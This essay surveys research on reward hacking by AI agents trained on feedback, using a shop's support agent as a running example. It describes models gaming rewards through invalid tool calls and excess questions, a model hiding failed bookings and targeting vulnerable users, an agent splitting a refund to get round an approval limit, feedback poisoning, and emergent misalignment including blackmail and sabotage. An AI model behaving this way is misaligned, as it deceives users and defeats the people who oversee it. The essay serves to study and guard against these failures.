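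$$\text{gain in true quality} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{r}\left(\text{gain in reward} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

The term χ² measures how far the new policy has moved from the starting policy. Each pair of situation and action has a ratio, which is how often the new policy reaches that pair divided by how often the starting policy does. χ² is the average of this ratio over the new policy's behaviour, minus 1.

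Suppose r is 0.6 and training raises the reward by one standard deviation. If χ² is 1, the bracket is 1 − 0.8 = 0.2, so true quality has risen by at least a third of a standard deviation. If the agent had to change its behaviour more to get the same reward, with a χ² of 4, the bracket is 1 − 1.6 = −0.6. Quality may still have improved, but the correlation no longer guarantees it. The shop could estimate r from an audit sample.

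This penalty grows much faster than the usual KL penalty when behaviour is unusual. An action that has become 1,000 times more common contributes log 1,000, or about 7, to the average in the KL divergence, but 999 to the average in χ². The penalty also covers the situations the agent brings about, not only its individual choices. In a simulation of diabetes care, a policy that gave slightly less insulin each time looked close to the starting policy at every step, yet it took patients' glucose far outside the healthy range. An agent that takes thirty steps on a ticket can drift in the same way.

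The table gives true reward in four of their environments, with traffic and glucose in thousands. Higher is better.

| Training | Traffic | Pandemic policy | Glucose | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 |
| Imperfect reward, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 |
| KL penalty on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 |
| χ² penalty on actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 16.94 |
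| χ² penalty on situations and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | – |
| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | – |

In glucose control, penalising situations made a large difference, while penalising actions alone didn't improve on the starting policy. For the chatbot, each conversation was a single choice, so the two kinds of penalty were equivalent, and the advantage of χ² over KL was within the variation between runs. These results also use the best penalty strength in each case, and choosing it required the true reward, which an operator doesn't have. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) takes a more cautious approach and trains for the worst true reward that has the assumed correlation with the proxy.

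### Rare and enormous errors

A KL penalty can also fail for a reason unrelated to long tasks. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) models the reward as true quality plus an error and examines how often the error is extremely large. (Goodhart's law says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.) An error is *heavy-tailed* if the chance of it exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of x.

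Suppose a policy almost always behaves normally but, with probability 10/t, produces an output whose error is above t. These outputs add at least about 10 to its average reward, whatever t is. The table shows the policy's KL divergence from the starting policy in two cases.

| t | How often the policy does this | KL, if errors above t have a chance of 1/t³ at the start | KL, if the chance is e^{−t} |
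|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

With the heavy tail in the third column, the agent can get the same false reward with almost no KL divergence by looking for rarer and larger errors. Its ordinary work doesn't change, so true quality doesn't improve. With the light tail in the last column, the divergence stays near 10 no matter how rare the error is.

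Most of the shop's ratings are safe from this failure because an approval is worth at most 1. A reward in pounds is more dangerous, since one misrecorded order could add a million. Kwa and colleagues note that limiting the size of rewards prevents the problem. But if real gains and losses can be enormous, as in share trading, a limit also teaches the agent to ignore their size. A limit does not prevent ordinary overoptimisation either. For example, the reward for speed never exceeded 1, but optimising it still ruined the agent's accuracy.

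Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models and found scores that looked light-tailed, though they couldn't search every possible text. They proved that when errors are light-tailed and unrelated to quality, and quality has no upper limit, weakening the KL penalty raises true quality without limit. Yet quality fell in Gao and colleagues' experiments. Kwa and colleagues think this is most likely because the errors depend on quality, so that the answers with the largest errors tend to be bad. This seems plausible for a supervisor too, since a reassuring note raises her opinion of a draft most when the agent hasn't done the check.

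Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) prove in *Whether or Where?* that best-of-n, which picks the highest-scoring of n answers, can do worse than picking at random if the scoring errors vary most among the worst answers. This can happen even when the errors are normally distributed. When the errors are unrelated to quality, the chosen answer's quality keeps rising with n if the errors are normally distributed, but eventually falls back to the average for answers picked at random if they are heavy-tailed.

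### What decides whether optimisation helps

Operators can still use partial measures despite these results, because every measure of office work is partial and moderate optimisation helped in most of the experiments above. Yang and colleagues' model improved for its first 240 steps. With a suitable penalty, Laidlaw and colleagues' policies beat the starting policy in all four environments, although optimising the same rewards without a penalty was disastrous. Stopping too early can also forgo improvement. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) derives a stopping point that is safe for every true reward close enough to the measured one, but notes that for most of those true rewards, more training would have brought further gains.

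Using several imperfect measures can also limit the harm from optimising any one of them. Suppose the shop adds a measure of accuracy but gives it only 70% of the weight it deserves, so the reward is √s + 0.7√a. The agent then settles at s = 0.67, where true quality is 1.39, up from 1.34 at the start, and it stays there however long training lasts. This result depends on the square roots, which give each measure diminishing returns. If the reward were s + 0.7a, a unit of speed would always earn more than a unit of accuracy, and the agent would again abandon accuracy. A second measure therefore works best when each measure has diminishing returns or when there is a minimum standard for accuracy.

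The second measure also must not share the first one's mistakes. *STAR-GRPO* (2026) describes a method in which a judge from a different company determines how heavily training relies on the main judge's score. Outside evaluators rated the resulting work higher than work from ordinary GRPO, even though the main judge scored it lower (0.549 versus 0.564).

How far an operator can safely go depends on what the highest-scoring work is really like. Gui and colleagues make this precise for best-of-n. Rank the agent's possible drafts by reward from u = 0 at the bottom to u = 1 at the top, and let Q(u) be the true quality of drafts at rank u. The average quality of the best-scoring of N drafts is

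$$V(N) = \int_0^1 Q(u)\, N u^{N-1}\, du$$

As N grows, the weight N u^{N−1} concentrates near u = 1. With 64 drafts, about half of the winners come from the top 1%. V can fall only if Q falls somewhere, so some drafts must have higher rewards but lower quality than others.

Suppose 68% of drafts in the bottom nine-tenths are good, 90% of those in the next 9% are good, and only 40% of those in the top 1% are good, because many of the top 1% contain the false note about finance.

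| Drafts to choose from | Chosen drafts that are good |
|---|---|
| 1 | 70% |
| 8 | 77% |
| 16 | 78% |
| 64 | 66% |
| 256 | 44% |

Using the same reward to pick the best draft improves the work with 16 drafts and damages it with 64. Training towards high rewards has a similar weakness, though this formula doesn't cover it. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) also argues that a reward's accuracy among the best answers matters more than its average accuracy.

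Such failures may be uncommon when a program chooses among only a few dozen answers. Gui and colleagues tested learned reward models on 32 answers per question in mathematics, science, general knowledge, programming and following instructions. Failures among the top-scoring answers were rare and occurred only in programming. But the results can't show what would happen with more answers, because a flaw that affects only the top thousandth of answers hardly matters until the program chooses among about a thousand.

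Somebody has to check the quality of high-scoring work to find such a flaw. Gui and colleagues compared the top-ranked answers with the average in one half of their data, and used the result to limit N. This predicted where a limit would help in the other half about as well as ordinary ranking accuracy did. A purely random audit of 100 of the shop's drafts would include only about one from the top-scoring 1%, so the shop should give the highest-scoring drafts a much larger chance of review and correct for this uneven sampling when it estimates overall quality.

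## Agents that change the feedback they receive

Besides discouraging complaints, an agent can change the feedback it receives by influencing which of its work people judge, what they can see of that work, and how they feel about it.

Suppose the shop scores its agent only on the tickets that the agent closes itself. The agent starts passing the 200 hardest tickets each month to staff. It used to handle 40 of these well. It still handles 660 of the other 800 well, so its measured success rises from 70% to 82.5%, although it handles 40 fewer tickets well. Passing hard tickets to staff may be sensible, but the score would rise just as much if the staff had no time to handle them.

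### How Composer avoided bad rewards

Jackson and colleagues describe two habits of this kind in Composer, the coding model that Cursor trains on live use. Each five-hour training cycle starts with billions of tokens from users' sessions with the current version. Cursor turns the users' reactions into rewards and uses them to update the model's weights. It then tests the new version, including on its own benchmark, CursorBench, and releases it if nothing important has got worse. Cursor measured small improvements in edit persistence and user reactions with an A/B test, which compares versions given to different users. Response delays also fell by 10.3%.

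Composer also learned to avoid bad rewards without doing better work. To read a file or run a command, it writes a *tool call*, an instruction in a fixed format. Cursor originally discarded every training example that contained an invalid call. Composer learned to write invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, which kept those failures out of the training data.

Discarding an example doesn't reward it, so it may seem odd that training encouraged this. An invented scoring rule shows how it can happen. Let a success earn +1, a failure −1 and a discarded example nothing. If the model succeeds at a task with probability p, an honest attempt earns on average

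$$p - (1-p) = 2p - 1$$

An attempt at a task with a 20% chance of success earns −0.6 on average. Training makes such attempts less likely, and since the probabilities of all outputs add up to 1, the broken call becomes more likely. Cursor fixed this by including broken calls as negative examples. Under the invented rule, a broken call would then earn −1, and any attempt with some chance of success would do better on average.

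Composer also learned a subtler habit of putting off risky edits by asking the user a clarifying question. Part of its reward came from the edits it made, so it couldn't lose reward for code it didn't write. Cursor wants Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous, but because of a quirk in the reward function, asking never became a disadvantage. If the reward function had stayed the same, Composer would have edited less and less. Cursor noticed the falling rate of edits through monitoring and changed the reward function to stabilise it.

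Questions are harder to score than broken calls because some of them are useful. If the invented rule subtracted 0.2 for each question, the model would attempt any edit with more than a 40% chance of success, down from 50%. But neither threshold depends on whether the user's answer would help, which it can when a request is ambiguous but not when a bug is clearly described and hard to fix.

### Do users expose reward hacking?

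Jackson and colleagues accept that reward hacking is a bigger risk in live training, because the model can exploit a flaw anywhere between the user's reaction and the final reward. But they argue that it is also harder to get away with. A model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score, whereas people who need working code are less likely to accept the result, so each attempted hack helps reveal the flaw it exploits.

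This is a good argument about failures that users notice, but Cursor says it found the excess clarifying questions through monitoring. A user who gets one unnecessary question will probably just answer it, and only somebody who tracks the rate of edits over many sessions can see the pattern. Jackson and colleagues also write that if the reward truly captures what users want, raising it must improve the model. That is true by definition, but both failures occurred because the reward didn't capture what users wanted.

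Users may also fail to notice harm that builds up slowly. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) compared 806 open-source projects that adopted Cursor with 1,380 similar projects that didn't. In the first month, the adopters added three to five times as much code as they otherwise would have, but this gain disappeared after two months. Warnings from automatic code checkers rose by 30% and code complexity by 41%, and these increases lasted. The accumulated problems slowed later work.

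Most of these projects adopted Cursor between August 2024 and March 2025, so the study doesn't test the live-trained Composer. It is still relevant to Composer's reward because developers kept code that later slowed their own work, and a high rate of persistent edits can't rule out that kind of slowdown. Code may also harm people who never see it. If an agent writes code that stores passwords insecurely, the developer may be satisfied with it until an attacker steals her customers' accounts.

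### The GPT-4o update

Users can also like harmful behaviour. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a model in ChatGPT, that made it much more *sycophantic*, meaning eager to please. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the GPT‑4o update included a new reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, as well as changes to the use of memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The company added that user ratings sometimes favour agreeable answers and had probably amplified the shift. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published a few days earlier, OpenAI said that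 it had focused too much on short-term feedback and hadn't fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

Before the release, the new model generally did well on automatic tests, and the small group of users in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but they didn't explicitly report sycophancy, and OpenAI had no release test for it. The company released the model because of the users' favourable reactions, a decision it later called wrong. After two days of monitoring, it changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday 27 April. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

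OpenAI's A/B tests use thumbs ratings, direct comparisons between answers and patterns of use. If flattery wins approval during training, it can win approval in these tests too, so the favourable result was weak evidence that the new signal had done no harm. Wider use exposed the problem within a few days, which gives Cursor's argument some support. But the change was conspicuous, and the product had 500 million weekly users. A small operator whose agent became slightly too agreeable might not notice for months.

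### Learning which users to mislead

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested how far training on users' approval can change a model's behavior. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with safety training, and had other language models play the users. In each round, the model talked with these simulated users, received ratings and trained on the best- and worst-rated conversations. The experiments used about 128,000 opening situations in four settings.

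| Setting | What earned good ratings | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style conversation | Support for a harmful wish, such as taking drugs | To encourage the wish |
| Booking assistant | A booking that seemed to succeed | To hide failed bookings, or to talk the user out of travelling |
| Advice about a risky act | A good experience after trying it | To leave out the dangers |
| Political questions | Agreement | To endorse even extreme views |

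The booking assistant is the example closest to office work. Its booking tool always returned an error, which the user couldn't see. Users tended to give bad ratings when the model mentioned the error, so it learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded. Before training, the model behaved properly almost everywhere, except in some of the advice conversations. The harmful habits appeared within a few rounds of training.

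In those runs, every user rewarded harmful behaviour. Williams and colleagues then repeated the therapy experiment with only 2% of users rewarding it. The model learned to encourage these users' harmful wishes and gave appropriate advice to the others.

A small minority can have this effect because a model can answer different users differently. Let g be the share of vulnerable users. Suppose that a harmful answer earns a more than an honest one with them, and b less with everyone else. If the model can't tell users apart, the harmful answer pays only when

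$$g\,a > (1-g)\,b$$

Suppose a fraction g of users are vulnerable, and a model gains a when it gives a vulnerable user the harmful answer but loses b when it gives that answer to anyone else. If a and b are equal, giving everyone the harmful answer produces a net gain only when more than half of all users are vulnerable. A model that can recognise vulnerable users can give the harmful answer to them alone and gain an average of g·a per user, however small g is.

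An imperfect cue is enough. Suppose 2% of users are vulnerable, and a certain phrase appears in 90% of their messages and 1% of other people's. Then about 65% of the people who write the phrase are vulnerable, so if a and b are equal, the agent gets better feedback on average by giving the harmful answer whenever the phrase appears. In the experiment, the cues came from descriptions of the users' characters. These portrayed vulnerable users as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, but the effect persisted when the descriptions left this out.

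Attempts to reduce the harmful behaviour had mixed results. Williams and colleagues added ordinary safety examples to the training data, but harmful behaviour remained common in the therapy setting even when these examples made up 75% of the data. They did improve the model's scores on public tests of sycophancy and toxicity, which made it look safer than it was. Even without the extra examples, a model trained on users of whom 2% were vulnerable scored no differently from the original model, because the tests contained nothing that triggered the harmful behaviour.

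Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some settings. In the booking setting, it stopped the assistant from falsely claiming success, but the assistant then learned to discourage people from travelling, for instance by mentioning the weather at their destination. The filter caught open lies more reliably than attempts to discourage travel, and these attempts still helped the assistant avoid bad ratings.

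These experiments show that training can produce such behaviour, but they don't measure how often it will. The researchers chose settings where they expected it, and they call the advice setting unrealistic because its users enjoyed the harmful act. The booking result needs fewer special assumptions, because any customer can believe a false confirmation if she can't see the tool's error message. She would find out eventually, but her complaint would affect training only if the developer waited for it and linked it to the right conversation. Larger models, up to the 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2, also learned harmful habits in this kind of training.

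There is now some evidence that real users report harm only when they recognise it. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) classified more than 500,000 conversations that users of the chatbot Claude had rated. Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with a moderate or severe potential to distort their beliefs, values or actions, for example because Claude confirmed a groundless suspicion. Approval was also above average where users seemed to have adopted a false belief. It was much lower where they showed signs of having acted against their own wishes, such as regret over sending a message that Claude had drafted.

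This is a correlation, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more honest answer. The paper also tested a reward model trained for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. Using it to choose the best of up to 32 answers didn't make harmful answers much more or less common. Raw approval may therefore be a more dangerous reward than the score from such a model.

### Reviewers who see part of the work

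The false bookings depended on what the user couldn't see. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, give a general theory of this. Their reviewer sees only part of what the agent did, forms a belief about the rest and rates the work by how good she expects it to be. For a policy π, let J(π) be the average true value of its work and J_obs(π) the average value that the reviewer believes it has. Then

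$$J_{\text{obs}}(\pi) - J(\pi) = E^{+}(\pi) - E^{-}(\pi)$$

where E⁺ is the average amount by which she overrates the work and E⁻ the average amount by which she underrates it.

Training on the reviewer's ratings leads towards the policy that looks best. Suppose that this policy isn't the best one, and that the best one doesn't look best. The best-looking policy then has a higher J_obs and a lower J than the best policy, so the left side of the equation is larger for it. The right side must be larger too, so the reviewer overrates its work more, underrates it less, or both. Lang and colleagues call the increase in overrating *deceptive inflation* and the decrease in underrating *overjustification*, because the agent gives up real value to make its good work visible. The proof assumes that the same work always looks the same to the reviewer.

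In two examples, an agent installs software and a reviewer reads the log. In the first, the agent learns to suppress error messages. The reviewer would rather not have a long log, but in the second example the agent learns to write one, because she might take a short log to mean that the agent skipped the installation.

Both can happen in the shop. Suppose half the agent's refund attempts fail. A paid refund is worth 10, a failure the agent reports is worth −5, and a failure it hides is worth −8 because nobody fixes it. When a report doesn't mention the refund, the supervisor thinks there is a 25% chance that the agent hid a failure and a 75% chance that it attempted nothing, which is worth 0. She therefore estimates the outcome's value at −2. In a separate task, a checked payment date is worth 10 and an unchecked one is worth 0. When the agent doesn't mention checking, the supervisor thinks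 there is a 60% chance that it did. Having to read a full log is worth −2 to her.

| What the agent does | True value | Value to the supervisor's eye |
|---|---|---|
| Reports failed refunds | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Leaves failed refunds out of its report | 1.0 | 4.0 |
| Checks the payment date without mentioning it | 10 | 6 |
| Checks the date and attaches the full log | 8 | 8 |

In both tasks, training on her ratings favours the worse habit. To make hiding failures unattractive, she would have to suspect a hidden failure in more than 62.5% of reports that don't mention the refund. More suspicion about unmentioned checks, however, would give the agent even more reason to attach logs.

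A trainer who knew exactly what the reviewer saw and believed could look for values that would explain her ratings given those beliefs. Lang and colleagues show that this works for the long log, where the ratings are enough to recover the true values. It doesn't always work for hidden errors. A successful installation looks the same to the reviewer whether or not the agent switched off the error messages, so her ratings reflect only an average over the two cases. A reward that greatly favours switching them off can therefore fit the ratings perfectly.

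In four small simulations, ordinary training never found the best policy. Training that accounted for the reviewer's limited view found it in three, although the researchers attribute one success to luck. Small mistakes about the reviewer's beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred values, provided that knowing those beliefs exactly would have determined the values. Supervisors also differ in what they assume about an agent's unseen work, and a shop is unlikely to know these assumptions precisely.

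### Reward hacking during a single task

Agents can exploit feedback without any training, because they react to it while they work. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) had one copy of a language model edit 23 college application essays while another copy scored each draft and suggested changes. The editor revised every essay five times. Human annotators scored the drafts separately, using the same written criteria.

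With GPT-3.5, the AI judge's scores rose well above the human scores, which fell after the last revision. Another copy of the model scored each draft without seeing the earlier conversation, and its scores stayed close to the human ones, so poor judgement alone doesn't explain the gap. The gap was clearest when the editor and judge saw the same earlier drafts, and it was no longer statistically significant when one saw more of them than the other. Pan and colleagues suggest that the shared history led the editor and judge to misread the criteria in the same way. The exceptions were grammar and punctuation, for which human and AI scores kept rising together.

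The effect was weaker in GPT-4, and annotators also thought its later drafts improved. Both models are now old, but *COBALT* (2026) found that more recent models, given programming tasks with some incorrect tests, still often changed their code to satisfy those tests. Training on examples with wrong feedback reduced this but didn't eliminate it.

Sometimes the agent achieves its stated goal but causes harm elsewhere. Pan and colleagues describe a model that revised tweets to get more engagement from simulated readers, and the tweets became more toxic. *LCO* (2026) uses this kind of case to define in-context reward hacking for agents as work becoming more helpful but less safe over the course of a task. Suppose the shop's agent tries to pay a £300 refund, gets an error because its limit is £200, and then pays two refunds of £150. The customer is happy and the error is gone, but the agent has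 evaded a limit meant to make sure a person checks large payments.

Freezing the model's weights doesn't prevent this. If the agent also saves successful procedures as notes, it may store the split refund as a solution and reuse it with the next customer.

### Feedback from people who want to corrupt the model

Some users give misleading feedback on purpose. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) studies an attacker who can only write ordinary requests and vote on the answers. The attacker gets the model to produce a false claim some of the time and approves it whenever it appears. If the developer trains on these votes, the claim can turn up in answers to other users.

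The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 2,000 rated answers, 200 of them from the simulated attacker. Before training, the model chose a false statement about an invented animal in 5% of multiple-choice questions, and afterwards in up to 65%. The same number of poisoned votes led it to use an insecure setting in 60% of open-ended programming answers. Scores on a general knowledge test stayed about the same, so that test wouldn't have revealed the attack.

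Mixing the poisoned votes with many honest ones gave little protection. In an experiment with false financial news, training on 100 poisoned examples among 10,000 honest ones raised the rate at which the model chose the false headline from 34% to 73%. Hillel and colleagues think this is because the poisoned votes all shift the model in the same direction, while the honest votes mostly concern other things and so don't counteract them. For instance, a thousand honest ratings of replies about delivery dates would do little to correct a false claim that a certain dishwasher catches fire.

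Most of these figures come from multiple-choice questions, which make the attack look more effective than it would usually be in conversation. In open-ended answers, the false facts and news had no effect at ordinary volumes. When half of 10,000 examples were poisoned, the claim about the animal appeared in 16% of answers. The insecure code spread more easily, perhaps because the model could already write it and training only had to make it do so more often.

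The shop gets about 80 ratings a month, so an attacker who submitted 100 would supply more than a month's feedback. This would be obvious if the shop recorded who sent each rating. It would be much harder to notice if the attacker used many accounts, or if an unhappy employee approved one kind of bad reply a few times a day.

### From reward hacking to other misbehaviour

Reward hacking may also change how a model behaves when there is no reward to exploit. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that models that had learned to cheat on programming tasks went on to misbehave more broadly. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) reports that the models sabotaged safety research, reasoned about harmful goals and pretended to share their developers' aims. Researchers call this spread of misbehavior *emergent misalignment*.

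The most reliable remedy was *inoculation prompting*, in which the developers told the model during training that reward hacking was acceptable in that task. The model still learned to hack, but the misbehaviour didn't spread. A plausible explanation is that cheating teaches a model to act as a dishonest assistant only when it goes against the developer's wishes.

Jose and Stastny repeated the experiment with Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. They gave it 103 programming problems with incorrect tests and hints about how to get past them, such as ending the program before any test ran. They then placed the model in unrelated situations where it could, for example, use blackmail to stop the introduction of a system that would monitor it, or frame a colleague for breaking financial rules. Misbehavior in these situations increased only when the model had learned to hack during training. With inoculation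 prompting, models that had learned to hack misbehaved about as much as models that had never hacked.

Jose and Stastny cite a different replication that found no measurable benefit from inoculation prompting. They also tried to give the model the same idea in advance, by training it on about 56,000 artificial documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way to find weaknesses. The model then described reward hacking favourably and defended it in debate. But after it learned to hack, its runs scored 0.37 to 0.55 for misbehaviour on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models that learned to hack with neither the documents nor the prompt. A model's statements about a behaviour may therefore be a poor guide to what it will learn from practising it.

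Inoculation prompting can also leave some misbehaviour in place. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained models on bad examples, such as insecure code and obvious lies, with a prompt that made the behaviour acceptable. The models passed the usual tests but misbehaved when a new prompt resembled the training prompt, even if the new one was innocent or had the opposite meaning. A model that learned to cheat under "cheating is fine here" might therefore misbehave when an operator writes "cheating is not allowed here".

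These models learned from fixed examples rather than by trial and error. The effect was smaller when they trained on their own outputs, as they would in reinforcement learning, but it didn't vanish. This matters because Anthropic has used inoculation prompting to train its production models.

Mixing bad examples with good ones also hid the problem. After GPT-4o was trained on 90% insecure code and 10% ordinary helpful answers, fewer than 0.4% of its answers to standard questions were misaligned. This rose to 25% when the prompt asked for the answer as a Python string, a format that resembled the bad examples.

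An operator's training data will usually be a mixture too, with a few rewards earned through exploits among many earned legitimately. Composer's broken tool calls were a much milder form of cheating than those in these experiments, so the experiments don't show whether such small habits spread. To find out, the shop would have to test its agent on work that resembles the tickets where it learned the shortcut, because general safety questions could miss the problem.

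## Safeguards for agents that learn from operators

Testing can find a bad habit only after the agent has learned it. Operators can also use safeguards to limit the damage while nobody knows whether the reward is sound. Some safeguards change how the agent acts or trains, and others are rules for the people who run it. The evidence for them varies a lot.

| Safeguard | Example in the shop | Main evidence |
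|---|---|---|
| Asking before acting | The agent asks a manager about an unusual refund | Mathematical proof |
| Several reward models | Five models score each draft, and disagreement lowers its score | Experiments with language models |
| Quantilisation | A program picks at random among the best tenth of drafts | Proof, and experiments in three simulated tasks |
| Approval in advance | A supervisor rates each step before the customer reacts | Experiments with a language model and a simple grid world |
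| Audit sample kept out of training | A reviewer checks 100 random tickets a month | Advice, though researchers use the same method in experiments |
| Outcome checks the agent can't influence | The shop looks for refunds in its bank records | Advice, supported by experiments in which agents exploited weak checks |
| Slow releases and rollback | A new version handles 5% of tickets first | Advice and company cases |
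| Doubts that can block a release | A supervisor can stop an update | Company cases |

### Asking before acting

Suppose a customer wants a refund that the shop's rules don't cover. The agent believes there is a 0.6 probability that granting it will keep a loyal customer, which is worth +10 to the shop, and a 0.4 probability that the claim is false, which makes granting it worth −20. Granting the refund is therefore worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2 on average, and refusing is worth 0. A manager who always judged correctly would allow the refund only when it was worth +10, so asking her is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6. If she wrongly refuses 20% of good refunds and wrongly allows 20% of bad ones, asking is worth 0.6 × 0.8 × 10 − 0.4 × 0.2 × 20 = 3.2.

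Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, analysed this choice for a robot that can act, switch itself off, or propose an action and let a person switch it off. The gain from asking, compared with the better of acting and refraining, is

$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}\big[\pi(U)\,U\big] - \max\{\mathbb{E}[U],\, 0\}$$

where U is the action's value to the person and π(U) is the probability that she allows it. They prove that Δ is never negative if the person judges perfectly. Such a person stops only actions that would have harmed her, so a robot that wants what she wants loses nothing by letting her decide. The gain is larger when the robot is less sure what the action is worth, and disappears when it is certain.

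Asking can be the wrong choice when the judge is fallible. The table repeats the refund calculation for different beliefs, excluding the cost of interrupting the manager.

| Chance that the refund is worthwhile | Grant it | Refuse it | Ask a perfect judge | Ask a judge who errs 20% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | −11 | 0 | 3 | −0.4 |
| 60% | −2 | 0 | 6 | 3.2 |
| 90% | 7 | 0 | 9 | 6.8 |

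If each interruption subtracts 1 from the value of the outcome, asking the fallible manager is worthwhile only when the chance is between about 42% and 83%. At the original 60%, asking stops being worthwhile once she errs more than 36% of the time. In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer her an off switch, because the car knows what it should do and the toddler is a poor judge. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the result to any belief and any pattern of human error, and shows that the best choice depends on only five statistics.

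Habit can break the original human-error model's assumption that people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. Late in a session, Anthropic's testers blocked only about 5% of the planted commands. If a manager approved every good refund and blocked 5% of the bad ones, asking her would be worth 6 − 0.95 × 8 = −1.6, which is worse than refusing every time. She would have to block more than a quarter of the bad refunds for asking to be better than refusing. Frequent questions can make the safeguard worse, so the shop should save them for actions that are large or hard to undo.

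The proof also assumes an agent that aims at the person's good and treats her refusal as evidence about it. Training on a reward doesn't guarantee this, as Composer's excess questions showed. An agent that is wrongly certain won't ask. The shop can set its payment software to require a manager's approval for any refund above £200, whatever the agent believes. The limit should apply to each customer's total, so that the agent can't evade it by splitting a refund.

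### Disagreement among reward models

A shop that trains a reward model on its ratings could train five and treat disagreement among them as a warning. Suppose the five models score an odd draft 0.9, 0.2, 0.3, 0.8 and 0.3, and all score an ordinary one close to 0.45. The odd draft has the higher average, 0.50, but subtracting the standard deviation of its scores lowers it to 0.21. The same adjustment lowers the ordinary draft only to about 0.42, so it ranks higher.

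Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues tested such groups, called *ensembles*, in *Helping or Herding?* (2023). They trained five base models that differed only in their random starting point and sample of text, then turned each into five reward models. All 25 reward models were about equally accurate on ordinary comparisons. But when choosing the best of 16 answers, two reward models built from different base models disagreed more than half the time.

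Ensembles of reward models chose better answers than single reward models did. For summaries of online posts, a larger reward model scored the summary chosen by a single reward model above the starting model's summary in 85.3% of cases, compared with 87.3% for an ensemble whose members shared a base model and 90% for one with five different base models. Subtracting the standard deviation of the members' scores from their average usually did no better than using the average alone. In reinforcement learning, cases where the reward rose but quality fell were most common with a single reward model and least common with the more varied ensemble.

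The ensembles still failed when all their members made the same mistake. After training for helpfulness, about half of the answers contained lists, compared with roughly 8% of those in the human comparisons. Summaries doubled in length. Models trained for factual accuracy instead wrote shorter summaries with fewer numbers, since a summary that states less can contain fewer errors. Every ensemble member rewarded these changes, so there was no disagreement to act as a warning.

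Each reward model's score can be treated as the true quality of draft y plus two errors, b(y) + e_m(y), where all the models share b and e_m is specific to model m. If the e_m are independent, averaging n models shrinks the typical size of that error in proportion to 1/√n but leaves b unchanged. Disagreement between the models measures only e_m. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that the trained policy likewise approaches the best one if the models' errors average out to zero, and otherwise settles on whatever their shared bias favours. Five reward models trained on one supervisor's approvals would probably all score the false note about finance highly.

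Longer training makes shared errors more damaging. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a model solved school mathematics problems, and its reward depended on how likely an evaluator was to answer "Yes" when asked whether the answer was correct. Accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, but with much more training it collapsed while the reward kept rising. The model had learned to repeat its answer and write phrases such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer". Averaging the scores of four different evaluators made the reward smoother but didn't prevent the collapse.

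Giving the evaluator a few known answers worked much better. With the true answers for 10% of the problems, accuracy stayed stable, and with 1% it declined only slightly. For the shop, 1% would be ten carefully checked tickets a month. But all the mathematics problems were of one kind, so a shop that handles refunds, repairs and deliveries would probably need more.

Varied ensembles also take a lot of compute, because each base model must be pretrained separately. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes designs that need less compute because several scoring parts share one base model, but Eisenstein and colleagues' results suggest that sharing a base model loses some of the protection. An operator could instead use judges from different companies, but this may help less than it seems, because leading AI judges share many of their errors.

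### Choosing at random among good actions

An agent that always takes the highest-scoring action will find any action whose score is far too high. MIRI, an AI safety research institute, gives the example of a program that makes money on the stock market without regard for whether it causes a crash. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) announced work by Jessica Taylor proposing a less extreme rule, *quantilisation*. A *quantiliser* starts with the actions an ordinary, trusted policy might take, ranks them by reward, and picks at random from the top fraction q. With q = 0.1, the shop's program could write 100 drafts and send one of the ten with the highest rewards.

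The rule makes no action more than 1/q times as likely as before. If D(a) is the ordinary probability of action a, Q(a) is the quantiliser's, and h(a) ≥ 0 is the harm the action does, then

$$\sum_a Q(a)\,h(a) \;\le\; \frac{1}{q}\sum_a D(a)\,h(a)$$

If one ordinary reply in 10,000 leaks a customer's data, at most one in 1,000 of the agent's replies will when q is 0.1. This limit holds even if nobody knows which replies leak data or why they score well. It also applies to each action separately, so the agent can't concentrate on one rare and enormous error, as it can under a KL penalty.

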